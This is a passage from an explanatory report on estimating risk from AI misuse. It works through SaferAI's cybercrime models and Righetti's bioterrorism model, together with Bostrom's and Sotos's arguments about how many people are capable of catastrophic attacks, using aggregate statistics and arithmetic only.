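Incident reports mostly count attacks that at least partly succeeded. The 2026 annual breach report from Verizon, an American telecoms company, covers 31,000 security incidents, including more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, according to SecurityWeek's *Verizon DBIR 2026*. This 71% share can't be used as a success probability because these records, like the terrorism databases, leave out most failed attempts. Breaches can also outnumber attacks, because one break-in at a supplier can expose many of its customers. About 48% of the breaches came through a supplier or other third party, according to Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026).

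Insurance claims come only from insured victims whose losses are large enough to claim for, so they are better evidence of costs than of the number of attempts. Threat intelligence companies track criminal groups through their software, their messages and the websites where they publish stolen data. This works fairly well for counting groups, but it undercounts failed attacks because criminals mostly advertise their successes.

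The largest totals come from counting automated probes. One figure for 2022 is 493 million ransomware attempts. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, published in December 2025 by the AI safety organisation SaferAI and outside experts, divides this among an estimated 3,000 criminals and gets about 160,000 attempts each per year, of which a handful succeed. The total probably includes every phishing email or every scan for a weak system. A computer can run a scan in a moment, and the scan nearly always fails, while an intrusion can take a team days of work.

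Counting probes and serious attempts alike makes the basic equation useless. SaferAI estimates that a serious ransomware attempt against a small or medium firm has a 6.4% chance of success and that a success costs about $0.8 million. Applying those figures to 493 million probes would give $25 trillion of damage a year, although the paper puts the cost of all cybercrime in the hundreds of billions.

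### Nine scenarios and four factors

SaferAI built models of nine kinds of attack, chosen because they were common, realistic and likely to change with AI:

| Attackers | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| An amateur with up to $1,000 | Redirecting a company's invoice payments through phishing |
| One to three people with about $10,000 | Stealing data with bought passwords; selling network access to other criminals |
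| About ten professionals with up to $1 million | Knocking services offline; ransomware against small and medium firms; ransomware against large firms |
| Leading state hacking units | Sabotaging a regional electricity network; sabotaging a much larger one |
| A top-priority state operation | Stealing designs from a weapons manufacturer |

Each model multiplies the number of actors, the attempts per actor per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage per success. The team first estimated a baseline in which AI gives attackers no real help, using data from police, security companies and the press, much of it two or three years old. It then re-estimated each factor for attackers with unrestricted access to AI of a given ability.

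Two sets of test problems defined that ability. Cybench consists of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench uses real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. Every question took the form "If an AI system could solve every problem up to this one, what would the factor be?"

Nine cybersecurity experts assessed the scenario of ransomware attacks on small and medium firms, in two rounds with a discussion in between. Each had to give about 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons. One such study costs $10,000 and takes eight weeks, according to SaferAI's own summary, *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*. For the other eight scenarios, the team instead asked a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer in the role of five specialists.

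### Ransomware against small and medium firms

In this scenario, an attempt begins when a group attacks a system it already knows is vulnerable. Scanning for such systems does not count as an attempt. An average attempt takes four or five days of one person's work, far less than the month that Righetti requires for a biological attempt.

**Actors.** Many ransomware groups are *affiliates*, which use a larger criminal organisation's software and give it a share of the ransom. SaferAI started with about 700 affiliates and assumed that 200 of them were teams of around ten people. It then kept the 40% that attack firms of this size, the 40% of those that both steal and encrypt data, and the 29% of those that get in through software flaws. That leaves about ten groups, with a range of one to 40. Multiplying the percentages assumes that these habits are unrelated, which is doubtful.

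The team estimated the number of attempts per actor per year in three ways. Six people working full time on attacks could in theory make six attempts a week, which the team halved to allow for delays, giving about 150 a year. The team also estimated 350 from records of past successes and 400 from the income a group needs to stay together. It chose 200, with a range from 75 to 500.

The figure of 350 attempts a year is uncertain because some of the evidence behind it is for successes per affiliate, and an affiliate can be a whole team. The figure assumes three or four successes per person per year and a 10% success rate, which means about 35 attempts per person and 350 for a team of ten. The ransomware operation LockBit had 190 affiliates and about 2,500 victims in four years, or roughly three victims per affiliate per year. If a team of ten has only that many successes, the whole team makes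 about 35 attempts a year. On the other hand, two convicted LockBit members each carried out at least 12 attacks in two or three years, which supports counting per person. The chosen figure of 200 attempts implies about 13 successes a year per team, which is between the results of counting per team and per person.

**Success probability.** The attackers must pass every step in the table, which gives the most likely value for each.

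| Step | Chance of passing it | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| Entering the network | 60% | 60% |
| Running malicious software | 50% | 30% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 21% |
| Finding valuable systems and data | 85% | 18% |
| Spreading to other machines | 65% | 12% |
| Collecting the data | 90% | 10% |
| Keeping control of the software | 90% | 9% |
| Copying the data out | 85% | 8% |
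| Encrypting the victim's files | 80% | 6.4% |

A successful attack causes about $0.8 million in damage. About 30% of victims pay a ransom, and the average payment is around $550,000, so the expected ransom is $165,000 per successful attack. Recovery costs another $650,000. Ransom and recovery costs are both volatile. In one industry survey, the average recovery cost across firms of all sizes fell from $2.83 million in 2024 to $1.53 million in 2025.

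Multiplying the four factors gives the baseline:

10 groups × 200 attempts × 6.4% × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

This corresponds to 128 successful attacks. The number of attempts is still very uncertain, even for such a common crime. Combining the low estimates for the number of groups and the attempts per group gives 75 attempts a year, and combining the high estimates gives 20,000, although the two inputs are unlikely to both be that low or both be that high.

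SaferAI checked the result against criminals' income. Its figures imply about $2.1 million in ransoms per team. If all 3,000 affiliate members earned at the same rate, victims worldwide would pay about $600 million a year, reasonably close to the $813 million that the cryptocurrency analysis firm Chainalysis counted for 2024. The comparison supports the estimated number of successful attacks but not the number of attempts, because half as many attempts with twice the success rate would bring in the same income.

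### What AI changed in the estimates

With the best AI of late 2025, the estimated risk was higher than the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, and it rose most for phishing by amateurs. It fell for state espionage and for ransomware against large firms, partly because the simulated experts thought that the AI tools of the time might mislead or slow down skilled attackers. The experts also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which removed some of the very high values that had raised the baseline average. Because this part of the fall comes from the method, the fall is weak evidence that AI made these attacks less harmful.

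SaferAI calls the change in the total number of attempts *volume uplift*. It is the number of actors times the attempts per actor with AI, divided by the same product without AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI raised the number of ransomware groups from 10 to 12, the attempts per group from 200 to 300, and the success probability from 6.4% to 9.6%. The volume uplift would be 1.2 × 1.5 = 1.8, successes would rise by a factor of 2.7, and yearly damage would reach about $276 million.

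To calculate how much each factor contributes to the increase, the team takes the logarithm of each multiplier, because logarithms turn a product into a sum. In the invented example, the extra groups account for 18% of the increase, and the extra attempts and better success rate account for 41% each. In the real models, no factor dominated across the scenarios. The rise in attempts per actor was never the largest contributor, partly because the simulated experts expected criminals who attempted more attacks to attract the police or run short of equipment.

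That last result may be too low, because the language model may have underestimated volume uplift in the eight scenarios that only it assessed. In the scenario that human experts also assessed, the model's probabilities were within 6% of theirs on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The experts also expected a much larger increase in total risk, more than ten times as large in some comparisons.

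The human experts disagreed much more about quantities than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. Part of the reason is that even a perfect AI could raise a 6.4% success probability only about sixteenfold, to 100%, while there is no fixed ceiling on how many people attack or how often. The experts also had little evidence about how an AI's ability to solve a harder puzzle would affect the number of criminals.

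### Barriers that are not technical

Some of the experts argued that the main obstacle to joining the ransomware business is social. LockBit, for example, asked new affiliates for a deposit of one bitcoin. Criminals also need a reputation for returning files, since a firm otherwise has little reason to pay them. AI that writes better attack software doesn't help a newcomer earn the trust of ransomware groups or victims.

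Others thought newcomers could do without an affiliation by using old, publicly available ransomware code, especially in countries with weak law enforcement. Existing groups might also switch to this kind of attack, which would increase the number of actors in the model without any new criminals.

Views were divided in the same way on how many attempts each group would make. AI could take over some of the slowest technical work, such as finding flaws and writing code to exploit them, so a group could make more attempts with the same staff. But a group that can attack more often may not want to, because each attack adds to the risk of arrest.

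The models treat the four factors as independent and defences as fixed. In the comments on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a reader objected that attacks might multiply rapidly once they became very profitable, and that victims with large losses would improve their defences. The team agreed that this was probably the models' biggest weakness, but doubted that asking experts for the total damage directly would work better. More attacks would increase the damage and better defences would reduce it, so it is not clear whether the models' estimates are too high or too low.

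### Newer models and newer data

AI has improved quickly since the experts gave their estimates, when the best model solved about 55% of the Cybench tasks its developer tested it on. By June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had essentially reached the maximum score, according to *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI. The group put the model about seven months ahead of the previous trend in hacking ability, mainly because it was much better at turning known flaws into working attacks.

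British government tests also show AI's hacking abilities improving quickly. The AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Mythos Preview solved 73% of its expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. In November 2025 the institute estimated that AI's cyber abilities were doubling every eight months. It shortened that estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026, and newer models then exceeded that pace, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*.

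SaferAI's estimates for "current" AI are therefore out of date. Its estimates for AI that can solve every problem in both benchmarks may be closer to the present, but BountyBench, the harder of the two, had a top score of only 12.5% at the time. The human experts' risk estimates also depended much more on BountyBench than on Cybench, so a perfect Cybench score alone is not enough reason to use the higher estimates.

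The attack data lag behind the models. Verizon's 2026 report covers November 2024 to October 2025, according to Positive Technologies' *Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026), and Mythos Preview did not exist then. Confirmed breaches rose from 12,195 in the previous edition to more than 22,000, but the total can rise simply because more organisations share their cases. About 31% of breaches began with attackers exploiting a software flaw, close to the 29% in SaferAI's ransomware model. This is a useful check on one input, though Verizon's figure covers breaches of every kind and doesn't measure the share that AI caused.

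As with terrorist plots, the evidence that attackers are using AI is stronger than the evidence that they are attacking more often. Bengio and colleagues note that AI companies have reported criminals and state-linked groups using their tools in cyber operations. According to TechTarget's *Verizon 2026 DBIR*, Verizon's latest report was the first in which researchers documented a state-sponsored attack carried out by AI. One case shows that such attacks are possible but isn't enough to estimate how often they occur.

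Epoch AI found that the number of serious software flaws on public record across 21 large organisations was 142% above the 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. These figures measure flaws rather than attacks, and defenders found most of the flaws while companies were spending heavily on AI to secure their own software.

Such discoveries could still lead to more attacks. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* points out that once a developer publishes a repair, attackers can learn about the flaw and target anyone who has not installed it. Organisations are slow to install repairs. According to Positive Technologies, those in Verizon's report had fully repaired only 26% of the flaws on an American government list of flaws known to be used by attackers. Data for 2026 would need to separate attacks on newly repaired flaws from other attacks to show whether the defenders'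 discoveries led to more attacks.

### From common attacks to catastrophic ones

Most cybercriminals have reasons to avoid a catastrophe. The experts in the SaferAI study said that ransomware groups tend to demand only what a victim can afford, because a larger demand might put the company out of business. Smaller victims also attract less police attention. Thousands of ransomware attacks are thus evidence about people who want their victims to survive and pay. Criminals can still cause more disruption than they intended, as when a ransomware attack in 2021 shut down Colonial Pipeline, a major American fuel supplier.

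States are the actors most capable of widespread destruction, and their motives differ from those of other attackers. In SaferAI's larger sabotage scenario, a state secretly prepares to cut off power to about a million American customers during a future crisis. It wants to cause billions of dollars of damage, but not so much that the United States would certainly retaliate. It has access to the network but doesn't use it until the crisis comes.

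Such an intrusion is hard to classify. Counting it as a failed attempt would make sabotage look difficult, when the attackers may be waiting. The rate of attacks also depends more on politics than on hacking skill. Suppose a state has access to ten electricity networks and will sabotage all of them if a crisis breaks out, which has a 2% chance each year. The average is 0.2 attacks a year, the same as a steady rate of one every five years. But the chance of a decade without an attack is 82% if attacks depend on a crisis, compared with only 14% if they come at a steady rate.

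AI could make the two kinds of attack less distinct by letting criminals take on larger targets. SaferAI tested this by comparing small and large victims. For ransomware, it estimated little increase in the number of groups attacking large firms. For electricity networks, the estimated number of attackers rose more for large targets than for small ones, but the number of successful attacks rose less. Most of these estimates came from simulated experts, so they are weak evidence.

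Insurance modellers treat everyday losses and catastrophes separately. CyberCube's *Cyber insurance in the age of Claude Mythos* distinguishes a sudden rise in localised losses from a change in catastrophe risk. A flaw in widely used software could raise catastrophe risk without much of a prior rise in localised losses, because a single attack could reach thousands of organisations at once. Extrapolating from ordinary ransomware losses would not capture this risk, just as a curve fitted to bombings does not capture the risk from an engineered virus.

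SaferAI's formula gives an average yearly loss, and experts find it hard to include very rare, very large losses when they estimate an average. SaferAI suggests modelling such losses separately and reporting the chance that damage exceeds a given amount. If a kind of attack has never been attempted, its baseline number of attempts is zero, and multiplying zero by any uplift still gives zero. An analyst would have to estimate the new attempt rate directly.

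## How lower barriers change the number of attempts and the risk

An AI system that makes attacks easier can raise the risk in five ways. More people may be able to succeed, more people may want to try, each attacker may try more often, attackers may switch to a more dangerous weapon, and a successful attack may do more harm. The evidence for these effects is uneven, and the number of attempts is not the best studied of them.

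### Evidence for each effect

Trials can measure whether AI enables more people to succeed. In biology, AI has helped novices a lot with computer-based problems, but the laboratory trial of novices found no clear benefit from mid-2025 models.

There is much less evidence that AI makes more people willing to attempt an attack, but Kempkey and colleagues explain how it might. A human mentor can answer questions and help when something goes wrong, which a bomb-making manual cannot do, but the mentor may turn out to be an informant. A chatbot offers some of the same help without that danger, so people who would never have contacted an extremist group might start planning alone. However, bomb-making manuals have been freely available for decades without causing a surge in sophisticated attacks, and Kempkey and colleagues conclude that carrying out an attack was harder than getting the instructions.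 If so, a tool that only supplies information should attract few new attackers, but one that also helps with the practical work might attract more.

More tries per attacker matter most in cybercrime, where a gang can attack one firm and then another a week later. In Righetti's model of bioterrorism, someone who fails and starts again within the same project makes only one attempt, so extra tries raise the success probability instead of the attempt rate. Suppose each round takes two months and has a 2% chance of success, independently of the others. A person who gives up after six months has about a 6% chance of success. If AI halves the length of a round, the same person can complete six rounds in that time, which raises the chance to about 11%.

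Mexican cartels are a good example of attackers switching weapons. They carried out five drone attacks in 2020, 107 in 2021, 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first half of 2023, according to figures that Kempkey and colleagues cite. A forecast for 2022 based on the 2020 figure would have been too low by a factor of almost fifty. The cartels relied on human skill, not AI, and they were violent long before they had drones. The attempt rate for one weapon can therefore rise very quickly without any change in how many people want to kill. The same may not be true of biological weapons, since cartels have far more use for a drone than for an epidemic.

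Evidence that AI has made attacks more severe is hard to find. The terrorist attacks Europol recorded in 2024 were arson, bombings, stabbings and shootings, and extremists used generative AI mainly for propaganda and hate speech.

Kempkey and colleagues rated how likely each term of the basic equation is to increase, in the near term and as AI advances. They used a British intelligence scale on which "realistic possibility" means slightly less likely than not.

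| Source of change | Attempt rate | Success rate | Severity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skills learned in war zones | Unlikely now and later | Likely now, highly likely later | Unlikely now, realistic possibility later | Moderate |
| AI help with planning | Realistic possibility now, likely later | Realistic possibility now, likely later | Unlikely now, realistic possibility later | Moderate |
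| AI help with coordination between groups | Unlikely now, realistic possibility later | Unlikely now, realistic possibility later | Unlikely now, realistic possibility later | Low |

The ratings measure confidence that a term will increase, not the size of the increase. A "likely" rise in attempts could be 1% or tenfold, so an analyst can't put these ratings into the equation. The ratings also depend on attackers getting access to capable AI, and Kempkey and colleagues do not forecast when that will happen.

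The two works also distinguish attempts from success differently. Kempkey and colleagues treat a larger pool of capable people as a reason for the attempt rate to rise, whereas in Righetti's model the pool grows because the probability of success rises. An analyst who combined the rise in attempts from the first with the rise in success from the second could count the same people twice.

### The bioterrorism model with AI assistance

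Righetti works through a scenario in which AI passes two tests. In the first, a randomised trial, AI enables an additional 10% of science and engineering graduates to make an influenza virus in a laboratory within three months. In the second, graduates using AI write attack plans that a panel of security experts scores at 7 out of 9 on average. In a 2023 study, teams of three people with only the internet scored 3.5.

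The scenario assumes no new safeguards. Graduates' laboratory success rate rises from 1% to 11%, and Righetti assumes that AI would also help the other groups. Operational success, the share who also manage everything outside the laboratory, stays the same. AI improves people's plans, but this is roughly offset because the people it newly enables are less able, on average, than those who could have made a virus without it.

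The table multiplies the central estimates by hand.

| | Biology PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory success | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% | |
| Operational success | 67% | 26% | 26% | |
| Capable pool | 20,000 → 40,000 | 52,000 → 572,000 | 52,000 → 520,000 | 124,000 → 1.13 million |
| Willingness, per million per year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 | |
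| Chance of an epidemic in a year | 0.12% → 0.24% | 0.03% → 0.69% | 0.01% → 0.21% | 0.16% → 1.14% |

These inputs come from Righetti's summary of the scenario, which gives slightly higher starting figures than the detailed estimates behind the 0.15% baseline. Righetti's simulation gives similar results: the capable pool grows from 89,000 to 981,000, the yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.05%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The 90% interval for the yearly chance of an epidemic with AI is 0.15% to about 13%.

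In the simulation, AI increases the number of people capable of an attack elevenfold but the risk only sevenfold, because the people it adds are less likely to try. Biologists make up 16% of the capable group without AI and less than 4% with it, and in the model they are 5 to 15 times as willing to attempt an attack as the other groups, even with AI. They account for about three-quarters of the risk without AI but only about a fifth with it, while the graduates' share rises from a fifth to 60%.

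If the willingness rates apply to whole populations, the number of attempts only doubles, from about 2.6 to 5.2 a year. The share of attempts that end in a successful release rises from 0.3% to 1.1%. The higher success rate therefore contributes more to the sevenfold increase than the extra attempts do.

The specialists who reviewed the model also expected the risk to grow by a smaller factor than the capable pool. Their median estimate of the pool rose nearly fivefold, from 75,000 to 350,000, while their median estimate of the risk tripled.

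A second scenario shows how greater severity can matter more than extra attackers. In this scenario, AI or another tool also helps people find more dangerous viruses. The pool of capable people stays at 981,000, and the yearly chance of an epidemic rises only a little further, to 1.3%. But Righetti raises the average toll of an epidemic from 2.5 million to 10 million, and expected deaths reach 52,000 a year.

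### How much depends on willingness

Righetti guesses that willingness doubles among people without biology doctorates, because more people might try if they knew AI had greatly improved their chances. Righetti doesn't report the result without this assumption, but it is easy to calculate from the inputs in the table above.

| Change | Chance of an epidemic in a year |
|---|---|
| No AI | 0.16% |
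| Willingness doubles, skills stay the same | 0.20% |
| Skills improve, willingness stays the same | 0.69% |
| Both | 1.14% |

Almost half of the increase disappears if AI improves skills without making anyone more willing. The risk still more than quadruples.

The two changes together add 0.97 percentage points, more than the 0.57-point sum of their separate effects. AI raises the number of capable people outside the group of biologists from about 104,000 to 1.1 million, so doubling willingness affects more people. In general, if a tool multiplies a group's chance of success by *a* and its willingness by *b*, it multiplies the number of successful attacks by *a* × *b*.

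Righetti's simulations show the same effect with larger changes. Expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if graduates' laboratory success rate alone rises to 10%, and below 33,000 if the share willing to attempt an attack alone rises to one in a million. If both rise, expected deaths exceed 100,000 a year.

Nobody has measured how strongly willingness responds to the chance of success. Righetti's guess implies a weak response, in which graduates become about 22% more willing each time the chance of success doubles. The table shows how the risk from graduates would change if the response were different.

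| Response to an elevenfold rise in success | Willingness, per million per year | Yearly chance of an epidemic caused by graduates |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.03 | 0.34% |
| Willingness doubles | 0.06 | 0.69% |
| Willingness also rises elevenfold | 0.33 | 3.8% |

The last row is probably too high. It implies that graduates would be slightly more willing than biologists to attempt an attack, although even with AI a graduate in this scenario would have only about a 3% chance of making and releasing a virus, compared with 27% for a biologist.

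People's beliefs about AI matter here as much as its actual abilities. If news stories exaggerated what a chatbot could do, more people might attempt attacks and fail, raising the attempt rate with little change in the number of successes. If a chatbot were better than its reputation, the people already trying would succeed more often, though the number of attempts might hardly change.

### When very many people are capable

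Some writers argue that if enough people can cause a catastrophe, one will probably happen even if almost nobody wants it.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. He thinks hundreds of people would each have destroyed at least one city, out of hatred, delusion or curiosity, or to extort others. He calls people who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves the "apocalyptic residual", and finds it plausible that more than one person in a million could not be deterred by any punishment.

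Such people do seem to exist. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) reports that the group R.I.S.E. wanted to protect nature by killing most of humanity with biological weapons. One in a million is also close to Righetti's estimate for graduates, which is 0.03 per million per year, or 1.2 per million over forty years.

If a share *q* of people belong to the residual and *N* people are capable, the chance that at least one capable person belongs to it is:

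1 − (1 − *q*)^*N* ≈ 1 − exp(−*qN*)

If *q* is one in a million, the chance that at least one capable person belongs to the residual is 10% among 100,000 capable people, 63% among a million and over 99% among five million. The formula assumes that capable people are as likely as anyone else to belong to the residual.

How dangerous lower barriers are depends on how much harm one person can do. Bostrom compares two weapons that each take five semi-skilled people a year to make. If the weapon is a single small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If it is a biological agent that kills billions after one release, Bostrom expects civilisation to be destroyed within a few years. Righetti's scenario is well short of this. About a million people are capable of an attack, but a release has only a one-in-five chance of starting an epidemic, which kills 2.5 million people on average. Bostrom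 counts civilisation as devastated if 15% of the world's population (over a billion people) dies or if there is an economic collapse of similar gravity.

Bostrom also argues that halving the residual would cut the risk by perhaps only 5–10%. Nobody knows whether it would take one attacker or hundreds to devastate civilisation with a future technology, and Bostrom treats each order of magnitude as about equally likely. Halving a number lowers it by about 0.3 orders of magnitude. If the possible requirements span three orders of magnitude, halving the residual makes a difference in about 10% of cases. If they span six, it makes a difference in about 5%.

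In Righetti's model, by contrast, halving everyone's willingness halves the risk. The models differ because Righetti expects far less than one successful attack a year. Halving the expected number makes little difference when that number is high. For example, cutting it from five attacks to 2.5 only lowers the chance of at least one from 99% to 92%. Efforts to reduce the number of willing people are therefore most effective while few people are capable of an attack.

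### A worked case

The physician John Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, adds time to the argument. *E* is the number of people or organisations able to end civilisation, and *P* is the chance that any one of them does so in a given year. The chance that civilisation survives for *y* years is:

*C*(*y*) = (1 − *P*)^(*Ey*)

Setting *C*(*y*) to one half gives the median survival time, about 0.7/(*E* × *P*) years. A Poisson model with *E* × *P* as the rate of successful attacks gives almost the same result.

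For *E*, Sotos counted about 180,000 scientists who had published at least five papers on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. The table combines that number with several values of *P*.

| *P*, per million per year | Expected attacks per year | Median survival | Chance of surviving 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.054 | 13 years | 0.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.018 | 39 years | 17% |
| 0.01 | 0.0018 | 385 years | 84% |
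| 0.001 | 0.00018 | 3,850 years | 98% |

The first row uses Righetti's willingness rate for biologists. These times are shorter if the number of capable people grows. If *E* grows by 2% a year, a median of 385 years falls to 108. Sotos concludes that civilisation would probably last for decades to centuries, even with optimistic values of *P*.

This conclusion holds only if someone discovers a technique that does not yet exist. The 180,000 scientists cannot end civilisation now, and Sotos counts them as people who could use that technique. The model also assumes that the weapon never fails. If only one attempt in a hundred worked, a median of 39 years would become 3,900. Righetti's 0.3 per million is the rate at which biologists *start* a month of work. Using it for *P* therefore makes the first row far too pessimistic for any attack that most people would fail to complete.

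Sotos's model also assumes that everyone has the same *P*, but real people differ, and someone might learn the technique specifically to use it. Sotos notes that a single capable person with a *P* of 1 is enough to reduce the survival time to nothing. The size of the capable group may therefore matter less than how easily a determined person can join it.

Risk estimates based on past events are much lower. Millett and Snyder-Beattie used several methods to estimate the yearly chance of human extinction from biological weapons or pathogen research.

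| Basis | Calculation | Yearly chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Survey at a 2008 conference | 2% by 2100, spread over 92 years | About 1 in 4,500 |
| Research on dangerous pathogens | 0.016–0.8% chance of a pandemic × 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 60 million to 1 in 1.3 million |
| Terrorism | One attack a year × (5 billion)^−0.5 × 10% | 1 in 700,000 |
| War | One war every two years × (5 billion)^−0.41 × 10% × 10% | 1 in 2 million |

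In the terrorism row, (5 billion)^−0.5 is the share of attacks that would kill more than five billion people if a power law held at that size, and 10% is the assumed chance that extinction follows. The rate of one attack a year comes from records that include hoaxes and threats, so it is too high for real attacks. A more serious problem is that the estimate applies the power law to death tolls far above those of any recorded attack.

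This calculation multiplies by the attempt rate, so ten times as many attacks would mean ten times the risk. It would match the survey's answer at about 150 attacks a year. But an AI system that made engineered viruses easier to produce would also change the share of attacks that could kill billions, which the calculation holds fixed. Millett and Snyder-Beattie acknowledge that their models leave out technology that spreads the ability to build advanced biological weapons, and call this the primary source of future risk. Their low figures are therefore not evidence against Bostrom or Sotos.

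### Replies to the argument

Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable to easy mass destruction and warns against relying too much on governance to prevent it. Past predictions of easy mass destruction have not come true so far. More than seventy years after Hiroshima, only nine states had nuclear weapons and no terrorist group was thought to have one. Forecasts made in the 2000s of major biological terrorism also failed.

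This record is a good reason to distrust confident predictions, but it is weak evidence of what would happen if the capable pool became very large. Suppose 1,000 people had been able to end civilisation for the past thirty years, each with a *P* of 0.1 per million. The chance of a catastrophe in that time would have been only 0.3%. We should expect thirty safe years while few people are capable, whether or not Bostrom is right about the future.

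As more people become able to attack, their average willingness to do so may fall, which would offset some or all of the added risk. In Sotos's model, the median civilization lifespan stays the same if the number of capable people (*E*) grows tenfold and the probability that each one attacks (*P*) falls to a tenth. The offset is smaller in Righetti's model. If each group's willingness stays fixed, AI cuts the average willingness of capable people by more than half. But the pool grows ninefold in the hand calculation, so the risk still quadruples. Average willingness could also rise if most people who want to cause an epidemic currently lack the skill.

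Attacks that are already easy give some idea of how low willingness might fall. Almost any adult in the United States can get a gun or a car, yet there are only 0.015 public mass shootings per million people per year. If a million people could end civilisation and were equally willing to do it, the median survival time would be about 46 years. Righetti thinks epidemic terrorism is more than ten times rarer than mass shootings, which would extend the median to at least 460 years. Low willingness can delay a catastrophe for a long time, but a very large pool of capable people would still be unsafe.

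Governments and companies can also keep the pool small by restricting access. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA for customers, instead of letting anyone buy a synthesis machine. Laboratories could screen their staff more carefully while a dangerous technique still requires special equipment. Cutting *E* from 180,000 to 18,000 would lengthen a median of 39 years to 390 years. Restricting access works for biology only as long as an attacker needs something that others can control. It would fail for a bomb made of glass, metal and a battery, and Bostrom considers constant surveillance of everyone for such cases. He says almost nothing about the downsides, which include the danger that a government would abuse such a system.

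Righetti recommends that AI developers also block dangerous requests with filters, remove hazardous material from training data, and limit who can use the most capable systems. These measures would reduce the help attackers get from AI while keeping most of its benefits for medicine and science.

The technology that helps attackers may also help defenders. Better vaccines and faster detection of outbreaks would reduce the chance that a release becomes a catastrophe. In Sotos's terms they lower *E*, because someone whose weapon no longer works isn't capable. If AI lets ten times as many people release a virus but defences make each release a tenth as likely to cause an epidemic, the risk of an epidemic stays the same.

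Sotos expects defences to arrive later than the weapons they counter. With 180,000 capable people and a *P* of 0.1 per million, a ten-year gap would mean about a 16% chance of catastrophe, and a one-year gap about 2%. Bostrom therefore recommends speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones, even if people will eventually develop both.

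## What uncertainty about attacker numbers does to risk estimates and decisions

Estimates of how many people would attempt a biological attack often differ by a factor of a hundred. Some conclusions about risk are the same at both ends of that range, but others, such as whether an expensive safeguard is worth its cost, can depend entirely on which estimate is used.

### When the attempt rate cancels out

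Suppose an AI system raises the success probability of an attack from 1% to 5% and changes nothing else. The risk rises fivefold however many people try, because the attempt rate λ appears in both the old risk and the new one:

new risk / old risk = (λ × *s*₂ × *h*) / (λ × *s*₁ × *h*) = *s*₂ / *s*₁

The expected number of additional deaths a year, λ × (*s*₂ − *s*₁) × *h*, depends on λ. If a successful attack kills 100,000 people on average, the system adds 40 expected deaths a year when λ is 0.01 and 40,000 when λ is 10. A laboratory trial can therefore support a claim about relative risk without information about attackers, but it can't show how many additional deaths to expect.

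If AI also makes people more willing to try, the analyst needs to know by what factor λ rises, but still doesn't need its original level. With several groups of attackers, even the ratio can depend on attacker numbers, because the overall ratio is an average of the groups' ratios, weighted by each group's share of the original risk. In Righetti's scenario, AI doubles the number of capable biologists but multiplies the number of capable graduates by eleven. The table uses those figures and varies the willingness rates, assuming that AI does not raise them.

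| Willingness rates | Yearly chance of an epidemic without AI | With AI | Ratio | Increase (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti's central rates | 0.16% | 0.69% | 4.3 | 0.53 |
| All three divided by ten | 0.016% | 0.069% | 4.3 | 0.053 |
| Only the biologists' rate divided by ten | 0.054% | 0.47% | 8.8 | 0.42 |
| Only the biologists' rate multiplied by ten | 1.24% | 2.85% | 2.3 | 1.6 |

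The last two rows use the ends of Righetti's 90% interval for biologists. AI multiplies the risk by almost nine if few biologists are willing, because there was little risk to begin with, and only about doubles it if many are. But the risk rises by nearly four times as many percentage points when many are willing.

### Why a median understates expected harm

Righetti's headline estimate for the world without further help from AI is 2,000 expected deaths a year, with a 90% interval from 146 to 35,000. The 2,000 is the median of the simulation's runs, but someone who doesn't know which run is closest to the truth should use the average, which is higher because the worst runs are much further above the median than the mildest are below it.

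Righetti does not report the average, but a rough calculation is possible if the results follow a log-normal distribution:

mean / median = exp(σ²/2), where σ = ln(top of interval / bottom of interval) / 3.29

The interval from 146 to 35,000 gives a σ of about 1.67 and a mean of about 9,000 deaths a year, roughly four times the median. As a check, the same method gives a mean yearly chance of an epidemic of about 0.4%. Multiplying that by the mean of 2.7 million deaths gives about 10,000 deaths a year.

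In the AI scenario, the mean is roughly 60,000 to 80,000 deaths a year, compared with Righetti's 14,000. The estimate of deaths added by AI therefore rises from Righetti's 12,000 a year to between 50,000 and 70,000.

The gap between the mean and the median grows quickly as the interval widens:

| Top of the 90% interval divided by the bottom | Mean divided by median |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 2.7 |
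| 1,000 | 9 |
| 10,000 | 50 |

This makes the mean sensitive to the tail of the distribution. About half of the 9,000 comes from the 5% of the distribution above 35,000 deaths a year, and about a quarter comes from the top 1%. An analyst who widens an interval out of modesty can multiply the expected harm without learning anything new. The natural epidemic records Righetti used have a similar problem. Most imply an average of 1 to 4.5 million deaths per epidemic, but excluding epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowers the average to between 0.4 and 1.1 million.

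### Which factor widens the range most

Righetti attributes the width of the final interval mainly to biologists' willingness and the deaths from the worst epidemics. A rough calculation for biologists alone supports this. If the factors are independent and log-normal, the squared logarithm of the product's range is the sum of the squared logarithms of the factors' ranges. This gives a full range of about 1,800-fold for deaths caused by biologists.

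| Factor | 90% interval | Share of the uncertainty | Range for deaths if this factor were certain |
|---|---|---|---|
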